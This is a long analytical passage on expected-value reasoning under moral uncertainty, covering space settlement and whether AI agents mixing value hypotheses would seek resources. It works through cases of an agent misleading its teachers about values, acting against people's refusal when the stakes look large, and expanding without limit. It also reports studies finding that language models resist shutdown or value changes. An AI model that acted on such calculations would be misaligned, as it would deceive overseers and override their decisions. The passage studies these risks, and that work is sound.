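which is zero when $p = 4/9$, or about 44.4%. With 45% credence in the Total View, the future is worth $5\times10^{21}$. With 44%, it is worth $-4\times10^{21}$ and extinction is better. One percentage point of credence, far less than anyone could justify with an argument, decides whether an enormous civilisation should exist. A future ten times the size would have the same threshold.

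The bounded hypotheses rarely regain their influence near the threshold, although the two linear hypotheses almost cancel there. Even at 44%, the remaining stake is about 500 million times the well-being of all 8 billion people alive now, if each of their lives counts for 1,000 units. The linear hypotheses would have to cancel to within about one part in a hundred billion before the interests of present people could decide the outcome.

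The threshold also depends on how the two views' scales are matched. If the views agree about good lives rather than bad ones, it rises to 8/9, so an agent with equal credence in each should prefer extinction to the middle future. Rozendal finds this matching more accurate. He objects that if the views are matched on bad lives, an agent with 50% credence in the Total View could never give happiness less than half the weight of suffering, even if its remaining credence were in the strict view, and he thinks this favours the Total View unfairly. But unequal influence isn't evidence about what the views imply. Forethought finds it plausible that ordinary and strictly negative utilitarians agree about how bad suffering is and disagree about what can make up for it, which supports matching on bad lives. An asymmetric view could also rest on the conviction that suffering is far worse than utilitarians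 realise, in which case Rozendal's matching would be right.

He also considers the reaction that no calculation should settle a disagreement this large, in which one side sees near-utopia and the other near-dystopia. He replies that the size of the stakes doesn't matter as long as the views share a scale. If it did, a very improbable view could escape the calculation just by claiming that a great deal was at stake.

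Rozendal sets strict views aside, partly because they imply that extinction is better than any future with some suffering in it. An agent that follows the expected-value rule can't set them aside if it has any credence in them. Strict views lower the average weight on happiness, which raises the ratio of happiness to suffering that a future must reach. Whether the agent then opposes expansion depends on what the future is like. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on a working paper in which he argues that an asymmetry about creating people does not support anti-natalism.

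Other hypotheses oppose settlement even if the settlers never suffer. Forethought mentions environmentalist perspectives on which the only good outcome may be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as an eternal nature preserve, and contrasts them with views on which such a preserve wastes nearly all possible value. If the environmentalist's hypothesis assigns a fixed value to each untouched star system, it is linear too, and the loss grows with each system settled. An agent has little basis for comparing the value of a barren system with that of ten billion lives. If wilderness has diminishing value, however, preserving a few galaxies would satisfy the environmentalist and the conflict would mostly disappear.

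An agent that expects settlement to be bad may still have a reason not to leave space empty. Forethought notes that views that tend to favour extinction might not do so if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and would be more likely than humans to create something terrible there.

### What to build

Two hypotheses can both favour expansion but disagree about how to use the resources. On a linear hypothesis, parcels of resources add value independently, so Forethought argues that some arrangement of matter must be the most efficient, and that the best future repeats it as many times as possible. That arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a computer the size of a sugar cube that runs a brief experience of bliss.

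Forethought expects the value of different arrangements to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few are worth vastly more than the rest, as with wealth or book sales. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might be capable of much more intense experiences. Survey answers are weak evidence about what an advanced civilisation could build, and Forethought relies more on the argument that the same resources could be used in so many ways that it would be a coincidence if many of them were nearly as good as the best.

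Theories of well-being would favour different arrangements of resources. Today they mostly agree about what helps people, because money, health and education are useful on any of them. But they would disagree about "happiness machines" that an advanced civilisation could build, which feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If conscious experience is all that matters, almost any other use of resources is a waste, whereas a universe full of these machines loses nearly everything if achievement and friendship matter in themselves.

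Under the expected-value rule, an agent would not share the planets between the two, just as Jane would not split her donations. Suppose the stakes are equal and each option has no value under the hypothesis that favours the other. With 51% credence in the hypothesis that favours the machines, every planet should go to them, and with 49%, every planet should go to rich human-like lives. An arrangement that achieved, say, 70% of the possible value on both hypotheses would be better, but such compromises may be rare if value is as fat-tailed as Forethought thinks.

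This disagreement hardly weakens the case for expansion, because some use of each planet always has a positive score. If an agent divided its linear credence equally among a thousand hypotheses that each valued only its own arrangement, settling a planet would be worth a thousandth as much as if they all agreed. In the calculation for all reachable galaxies, this would raise the credence needed to settle only from about 5 in $10^{19}$ to 5 in $10^{16}$. But conflict over whether a populated planet is good or bad can reverse the decision.

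### Expansion and haste

A linear hypothesis that favours expansion may still favour safety over speed. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay loses a huge number of potential lives, but he argues that a total utilitarian should care more about reducing the risk that settlement never happens. The resources will last for billions of years, while nothing we do now could plausibly delay settlement by more than years or decades. If the value of the future is spread evenly over at least a billion years, cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

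In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated the share of all attainable value that is lost to delay. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises his reasoning on its page about astronomical waste. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so without special evidence one shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of the attainable value per year. The observed rates at which stars burn out and galaxies recede seem consistent with this. The argument gives only an order of magnitude, but the comparison it supports would hold even if the estimate were far off.

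| | Share of attainable value lost | In galaxies, if 20 billion are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One year of delay | 1 in 10 billion | 2 |
| Ten years of delay | 1 in a billion | 20 |
| A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 20 million |

Losing two galaxies a year is an immense loss in absolute terms, but the expected loss from the 0.1% risk is a million times that from a decade of delay. At Christiano's rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting 100 million years. An agent guided by a linear hypothesis should accept a plan that starts settlement ten years sooner only if it adds less than one in a billion to the risk of losing everything.

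The disagreement about what to build gives the agent another reason to wait, because filling the galaxies quickly with the wrong arrangement could lose as much as never reaching them. Forethought suggests that the first wave of settlement could capture almost all the resources anyone will ever have, perhaps permanently, if settlers can defend a solar system more easily than others can attack it. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes events that permanently and drastically curtail what civilisation could become, as well as extinction.

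The same reasoning can favour speed. If each decade spent on one planet carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and settlement would remove that risk, an agent that settles sooner gains far more from the lower risk than from using starlight that would otherwise be wasted. An agent would also have reason to hurry if a rival with worse values were about to settle first. In both cases the reason is the risk of losing everything, and changing the date of settlement without changing that risk matters very little.

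Bostrom explains that person-affecting hypotheses can favour speed more directly, because people alive today may die of old age before settlement benefits them. Suppose that each year of delay reduces everyone's chance of living to see settlement by a hundredth, and that nearly all the value on the person-affecting hypothesis depends on this chance. To save a year, an agent guided by that hypothesis would accept about a 1% risk of extinction, which is 100 million times the risk that an agent guided by the Total View would accept. If the Total View dominates the mixture, it therefore tends to make the agent more patient.

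Forethought mentions that superlinear hypotheses, on which value grows faster than resources, would do the reverse. It calls them "ultra-fanatical" because they could favour accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. How much risk they justify depends on how fast value grows. If value is proportional to the square of the number of galaxies, a year's delay loses only about two parts in 10 billion of the value. But if each additional galaxy multiplies the total by $e$ (about 2.7), losing two galaxies to a year's delay destroys 86% of the value, and the agent should accept almost that much risk of extinction to avoid the delay.

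Forethought sets superlinear views aside as very implausible, but an agent that follows the expected-value rule can't dismiss them for that reason alone. If one galaxy has roughly the same value on the linear and exponential hypotheses, then 20 billion galaxies are worth about $10^{8.7\text{ billion}}$ times as much as one on the exponential hypothesis. A credence of one in $10^{100}$ in this hypothesis would be more than enough for it to outweigh the linear one.

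### Stakes larger than ours

The argument that puts linear hypotheses above bounded ones thus also puts faster-growing hypotheses above linear ones. A hypothesis with infinite stakes outweighs every finite one at any credence above zero, as the philosophers Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and Nick Beckstead each noted. By this reasoning, if an action raised the probability of an infinitely good outcome by one in $10^{30}$, the agent should choose it over settling every reachable galaxy.

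Infinite hypotheses don't agree with one another either. Finite linear hypotheses with opposite signs add up to a definite value, as in the case of the middle future. But if one hypothesis gives an option infinite value and another gives it infinite disvalue, the sum $\infty-\infty$ is undefined whatever the credences, so the mixture can't rank the option. This resembles the problem Wilkinson found with expectations on the Total View, but it doesn't depend on a particular model of future growth.

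The regress also has a version with finite numbers. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai asks what a total utilitarian should care about if a universe limited to $10^{120}$ operations is too small to matter. He considers the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a physical universe. Some of those universes would have far more computing power than ours, and some would be running simulations of ours. Our descendants might leave the simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology, or the simulators might let them out from altruism or a wish for company. Decisions made here could also affect a larger universe without anyone leaving.

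Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it can influence a universe with $10^{30}$ times the resources of ours, and values a life there as much as a life here. The expected amount at stake is $10^{21}$ times everything it could achieve in this universe. Wei Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us that uses some fraction of this universe's resources to look for richer universes and work out how to affect them. Settling galaxies might still be useful, mainly to supply resources for this work, but the number of inhabited planets would no longer measure success.

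Wei Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He thinks the analogy is loose because he doesn't recommend paying a mugger, only getting into a position to find out what the right thing to do is. A mistake anywhere in such reasoning could waste more than all the value in our universe, and no experiment would reveal it, so his priority is to make humanity better at philosophy. He hopes advanced AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to correct their users' errors rather than merely defer to them.

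Anyone who accepts the expected-value rule without limits should treat the regress as an extension of the argument, since each step is valid if the one before it was. But the original conclusion then fails, because linear hypotheses decide only between options that are exactly equal on every hypothesis with larger stakes, and few real options would be. Someone who used the argument to overrule bounded hypotheses but declined to consider infinite ones would need a reason for stopping there.

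If an agent ignores any probability below one in a billion, the estimate for extinction is unaffected, because it requires only about 1% credence in the Total View. The cut-off excludes the exponential hypothesis, and with it the case for settling on a credence of 5 in $10^{19}$. But it doesn't reliably exclude richer universes, since someone could reasonably think it 1% likely that our universe is a simulation inside a larger one. It also doesn't exclude an infinite universe, which cosmologists take seriously. It can exclude the claim that a particular choice changes how much value such a universe contains, if the agent's probability for that claim is low enough.

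Even if the linear hypothesis is true, an agent that can't decide where to stop would lose little by taking time to think. At Christiano's rate, thinking for a thousand years before settling anything would lose one ten-millionth of the attainable value, provided that civilisation survives the wait.

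## Whether an AI agent reasoning this way would seek resources

Few people make decisions by adding up credence-weighted values, but a designer could build an AI agent that does. Dewey's design, which uses a pool of possible utility functions, comes close to describing such an agent.

### Agents that learn what to value

According to LessWrong's page on value learning, Dewey arrived at this design by arguing against simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. He objected that an agent can maximise particular rewards without maximising what the designer values. The page compares his agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computation, so nobody could run it, but theorists use it to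 study ideal agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which give a value to each possible history of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Dewey's agent considers all possible utility functions, including some that grow linearly with resources and others that grow faster. A designer who wants an agent to keep an open mind about human values therefore also gives it the hypotheses that can come to dominate as resources grow.

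Designers want agents to learn values because a goal written in advance may contain mistakes, as Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem*. But an agent that learns values may interfere with the process that teaches them, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. Suppose an agent will judge its success by whichever utility function it ends up accepting. A linear function would score its success at a million units, and a bounded one would score it at 1. If misleading its teachers raised the chance of ending up with the linear function from 1% to 2%, the agent would expect to gain about 10,000 units. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. An agent that judges its plans by its present credences also gains nothing by misleading its teachers, because doing so does not make resources any more valuable.

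In 2019 he described a robot on a row of three squares, which can stay put or move one square each turn. One utility function gives it 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for every turn on the right square. If the robot has 50.1% credence in the first function and 49.9% in the second, spending 1,000 turns on the left scores 501 on the credence-weighted mixture, spending them on the right scores 499, and any division of the turns scores less than 501. The robot therefore goes left and stays there forever.

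He argues that this need not be a mistake, though it looks like one. Before anyone knew which function would turn out more likely, a supporter of either would have accepted a rule of serving the more likely one, because dividing the turns wastes at least one turn in the middle.

The result changes if returns diminish. Suppose a turn on a square where the robot has already spent $n$ turns earns $1/(1+\ln n)$ instead of 1. After two turns on the left, another turn there is worth $0.501 \times 0.59$, or about 0.30, while the first turn on the right is worth 0.499. He shows that if the robot gives later turns slightly less weight than earlier ones, it will keep returning to both squares forever, as long as neither credence is zero.

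With credences of 99% and 1%, however, the robot would spend about $4 \times 10^{42}$ turns on the left square before leaving it. These returns also diminish so slowly that they are nearly linear. Going from one million turns to ten million multiplies the total by about 8.6. A bounded hypothesis would therefore lose to a hypothesis with these returns much as it loses to a linear one.

An agent might also be unsure how fast returns diminish. If it has 99% credence that value grows with the square root of resources and 1% that it grows in proportion to them, then a million units of resources contribute 990 to expected value through the first hypothesis and 10,000 through the second. The hypothesis under which returns diminish most slowly tends to contribute the most.

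The robot does better by everyone's standards if some square scores well on both functions. In his example, a square that earns 0.7 on the first function and 0.5 on the second scores 0.60 on the mixture, against 0.50 for the left square. With planets instead of squares, the agent can also divide its territory, as in the proposals for sharing resources among hypotheses.

### When maximising a stand-in does harm

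The robot's pool contains the correct function, even if the robot neglects it. It's worse if the pool leaves out something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy, a simplified stand-in for true value, does harm, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In this model, true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on that feature could raise the proxy instead.

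Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True value is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best world has 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness, as a proxy for true value, reaches 4.25 happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each feature, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

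Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the harm can become as large as you like, provided that a neglected feature can fall low enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that low, and that their condition excludes any true value with a lower bound. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every reachable world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The world that starts with 3 of each feature meets this condition, but the one that starts with 2 of each doesn't.

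If the resource limit rose from 20 to 1,024, the agent that cares only about happiness would reach almost 10 units of it, which exceeds the starting value of 6 even with no beauty. If true value were $x \times y$ instead, a world without beauty would be worth nothing at any level of happiness. So whether an agent does harm by expanding in pursuit of a proxy depends on whether more of one good can make up for the loss of another.

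Neth's results are a reason to worry about what the pool omits, but they don't show that a linear hypothesis inside the pool does harm. They concern proxies that omit features, though Neth notes that a proxy may have a simpler formula than true value. A linear hypothesis about happiness may include every feature and still be wrong because value levels off as happiness increases. The results are also about the long run and don't establish how soon outcomes get worse.

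### What people's choices can teach

Few people accept total utilitarianism, so we might expect an agent that learns from people to discard the linear hypothesis quickly. Their everyday choices provide hardly any evidence against it, though. Take a linear hypothesis on which $R$ units of resources are worth $R$, and a bounded one on which they are worth

$$B\,(1 - e^{-R/B}) \approx R - \frac{R^2}{2B}$$

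The linear approximation holds when $R$ is much smaller than the ceiling $B$. When $R$ is a thousandth of $B$, the bounded value is 0.05% below the linear one.

Suppose the agent watches a person choose between a sure amount $r$ and a coin toss that gives $2r$ or nothing. The two are equally good on the linear hypothesis, but on the bounded hypothesis the sure amount is better by a fraction $d = (1-e^{-r/B})/2$ of its value. People don't choose perfectly, so let the person take the sure amount with probability $1/(1+e^{-10d})$. The table shows how many choices, on average, the agent must see to go from even odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the bounded hypothesis when that hypothesis is true.

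| Larger prize | Bounded value compared with linear | Chance of taking the sure amount if value is bounded | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B/1{,}000$ | 0.05% lower | 50.06% | About 6 million |
| $B/10$ | 4.8% lower | 56% | About 620 |
| $B$ | 37% lower | 88% | About 14 |
| $10B$ | 90% lower | 99.3% | About 7 |

A ceiling on value is therefore easy to detect if it is low and almost impossible to detect if it is high. If value levels off at around a thousand planets, even a choice about the whole Earth involves only a thousandth of the resources needed to reach the ceiling, and most human choices involve a few people. But at a million billion planets, this hypothesis differs by a factor of a trillion from one in which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

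If the ceiling is about one planet, evidence from fewer than 60 choices at that scale would bring the odds to 100 million to 1. Nobody makes such choices repeatedly, but the agent could ask people hypothetical questions, such as whether they would give up a guaranteed good future on Earth for a small chance of a vastly larger one.

The answers would still not rule out the linear hypothesis. Someone who takes the sure amount may think that value levels off, or may think that value is linear and dislike risk. If both explanations predict the same choices, no number of choices can show which is right. An agent that began with 1% credence in the second explanation would keep at least that much, which by Greaves and Ord's estimate is more than enough for the linear hypothesis to determine the outcome of the settlement case. Some people also hold linear views, so an agent that learned from everyone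 would find some evidence for those views.

### Resources serve bounded goals too

An AI agent might seek resources even if it gave no credence to a linear hypothesis. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Dewey cites, that money, energy and computing power help with most goals. An agent whose only goal is to keep one city safe could still use spare power stations and an army to defend them.

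The two reasons for seeking resources have different effects when acquiring resources means giving up something else of value. Suppose $R$ planets are worth $B \times R/(R+1)$ on a bounded hypothesis, and the agent must give up $B/1{,}000$ of value for each additional planet. The 31st planet adds $B/992$, slightly more than the agent gives up, but the 32nd adds only $B/1{,}056$, so the agent stops at 31. If the agent also has 1% credence in a linear hypothesis on which every planet is worth $B/5$, each additional planet has an expected value of at least $B/500$, twice what the agent gives up, so it never stops.

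If the agents gave up nothing by taking planets, both would take all of them, so we couldn't tell from expansion alone which kind of agent was expanding. Likewise, a present AI system that takes more computing power or access than its task requires may have misread its instructions, or its training may have rewarded the habit. Nobody has shown that any present system weighs value hypotheses in a mixture. Showing this would require evidence of how the system's demand for resources changes with the amount it already has, what it must give up to get more, and its credences.

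### What would weaken the push

A designer could try to keep linear hypotheses from dominating by giving them very low starting credence or leaving them out. If the designer leaves them out and one of them is true, the agent can never learn this. With low credence the agent can still learn it, but in Greaves and Ord's settlement estimate the credence would have to be below about 1 in 100 million, and lower still with more planets within reach.

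Common ways of choosing a prior make the problem worse by favoring value functions without a ceiling. AIXI halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit in the shortest program that can express it. If a bounded function takes 20 bits more than a linear one, because the program must state where the ceiling is, the linear function starts out about a million times more probable. Armstrong notes that any such penalty on complexity also lowers the probability of our real values, which are probably complicated.

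Russell argues that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it, because their objection is evidence that its plan is bad. London and Mohseni prove a related result, that refining one's own values is valuable in the way that gathering information is. If value grows linearly with resources, the agent also loses little by asking people first, since a year's delay forfeits only about one part in 10 billion of the attainable value.

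The difficulty comes when people say no. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in a linear hypothesis on which settlement gains 100 million times as much as it loses on the rival hypothesis. People always refuse when the rival is true. If the linear hypothesis is true, they still refuse, by mistake, with probability $e$. Acting without permission then has the higher expected value when

$$0.01 \times e \times 100{,}000{,}000 > 0.99$$

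so the agent would ask only if it thought the chance of a mistaken refusal was below about one in a million. (This assumes that defying people wouldn't make settlement any less likely to succeed. A weak agent that expected them to stop it would have more reason to comply.)

Much depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If it is trying to satisfy people's preferences, an informed refusal is nearly conclusive, so $e$ is close to zero. If it is trying to find out what is truly valuable, people can be wrong about that, and the chance that they are can easily exceed one in a million.

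Neth considers a looser form of control that he calls "chill optimization". People let a system maximise a proxy, switch it off when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. He points out that this works only if the system lets itself be switched off and people notice when things are getting worse, which is hard if the damage comes late or affects something they can't measure. He reports some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

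An agent with a ceiling on its utility would not expand because of a tiny credence that value grows with resources, however many planets it could reach, though Baker's objections to such ceilings apply to machines as much as to people. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough to prevent this expansion. If utility is the logarithm of the number of planets, a sure $10^{10}$ planets are as good as a coin toss between $10^{20}$ planets and one, so the agent is very cautious, but its utility still has no upper limit. A risk-averse agent may also want resources as insurance.

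**Fixed limits on action.** A designer could forbid an agent to hold more than a set amount of computing power, money or land, whatever its mixture of value hypotheses recommends. The limit must be an absolute rule, because a large enough gain would outweigh any finite penalty for breaking it. It must also cover indirect routes. An agent allowed to own one data centre could persuade a government to settle space, or could design a successor without the limit. If expansion would be good, the limit would prevent that good, though people could raise the limit later.

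Some developers' published principles resemble such limits. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework, and should not seek power in unauthorised ways. Support for human oversight takes priority over a model's broader ethical judgement, and this priority is meant not to depend on the model's other reasoning. A commitment of that kind would be outside the mixture, so a linear hypothesis could not outweigh it. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models to pursue, as ends in themselves, goals such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. Their guidance on contested moral questions is mostly about how to present different perspectives. Neither document instructs models to multiply credences by stakes. Both describe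 what the companies want, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

### How language models choose

Researchers have tested language models for some traits of such an agent, measuring whether their preferences are coherent, how they respond to quantity, and whether they follow expected value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility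 more than 60% of the time.

Their results on quantity bear most directly on linear value. To compare goods such as lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of units, and they report that it often fits very well. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas on a linear hypothesis the second step adds a hundred times as much. This counts against the idea that these models value lives linearly, but it doesn't show a ceiling, because a logarithm never stops rising. The curve describes the quantities the researchers asked about, which says little about billions of planets.

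They also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models had a moderate preference for outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, and this preference showed no trend with capability. More capable models were more opposed to coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. These results don't show why a model ranks an outcome highly, and a model could favour gaining power without weighing any hypotheses about value.

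Critics doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most choice-worthy. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 100 of these sets of versions and 16 model configurations, models passed this test on average 59.5% of the time, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

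| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

These models did better when they could reason before answering, but larger models did not reliably do better. The test is strict because one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. Choices mostly rose along the ladders, and when asked directly which of two steps was better, the models were right about 97% of the time. The researchers also left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so they tested whether models respond consistently to better outcomes, but not how they respond to larger numbers of lives.

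In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make over 1.2 million choices, either with no added context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the utility measurements, the overall order of 50 outcomes stayed nearly the same across contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest.

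That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a fixed set of values from a model, but it would matter less for whether the linear hypothesis dominates. If the exchange rate between two hypotheses moved by a factor of 2.47, Greaves and Ord's estimate of the credence needed for settlement would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 40 million. The linear hypothesis would lose its influence only if the exchange rate shifted by many orders of magnitude, or if the model had no stable exchange rate.

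Other studies also suggest that language models' preferences are inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' answers about single items and about priced offers do not fit one underlying dollar value for each item. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of 22 models changed their moral choices with context, including how strongly the question stressed consequences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' stated preferences differ substantially from those their decisions reveal.

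Current models mostly follow expected value when they make risky choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models a choice between a gamble and a sure option. The table shows how often some of them took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble has higher expected value | Gamble has lower expected value | Equal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
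| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

Except for GPT-4o mini, these models usually avoided the gamble when the expected values were equal, which suggests mild caution. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and o3 always took the risk-free option when forced to choose between options of equal expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini were more risk-averse than human participants in lottery games.

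Breaking ties in favour of the safe option is very different from having a ceiling on utility. The formula for bounded value, $B(1-e^{-R/B})$, is also a standard formula for risk-averse utility. Under this formula, a model whose ceiling is far above the sums in a gamble would choose almost exactly as a risk-neutral one does. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted many utility curves, including linear, power and exponential ones, to models' choices. A researcher could use the same method with much larger amounts to test for a high ceiling.

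*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) comes closest to measuring utilitarian values. It found that models strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's good and strongly reject harming some people to help others. Impartial concern is part of total utilitarianism, while the rejection of harm would restrain an agent that held it. The benchmark doesn't test whether models value a thousandth populated planet as much as the first.

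### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to measure whether a model's choices follow a mixture of value hypotheses as resources grow. A researcher could start by telling a model its credences in two hypotheses and asking it to choose between improving life on Earth and settling $R$ planets. Settlement loses 1 unit of value on a bounded hypothesis and gains 1 unit per planet on a linear one. The researcher would vary $R$ from one planet to many billions and record where the model switches to settlement, because different rules for deciding under uncertainty about value predict different switching points.

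| Rule | 10% credence in the linear hypothesis | 1% credence | 0.01% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | More than 9 planets | More than 99 | More than 9,999 |
| Risk-weighted, with credence squared | More than 99 | More than 9,999 | More than 99,999,999 |
| Expected utility, with gains capped at 10 units | More than 9 | Never | Never |
| Follow the most probable hypothesis | Never | Never | Never |

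A model given these numbers might simply do the sum because the question looks like an exercise. The researcher should therefore pose the same problem about money, to see how the model handles the arithmetic alone, and then repeat the planets version without stating any credences. Before that version, the researcher would use separate conversations to estimate the model's credence in each hypothesis. If the model used the expected-value rule, models or contexts with one-hundredth the credence in the linear hypothesis should switch at about a hundred times as many planets.

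Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict actions, so the experiment also needs a simulated task. The model would run a project with a clear finishing point and could buy as much additional computing capacity as it judged appropriate, at a fixed price. A model pursuing only the project would stop buying once more capacity hardly improved its chance of success. If it kept buying, the researcher could vary how many lives the surplus could support. If purchases rose with that number, and fell when the model's credence in linear value was lower, that would be evidence that the mixture was driving them. If they stayed the same, that would suggest another cause, such as a habit from training.
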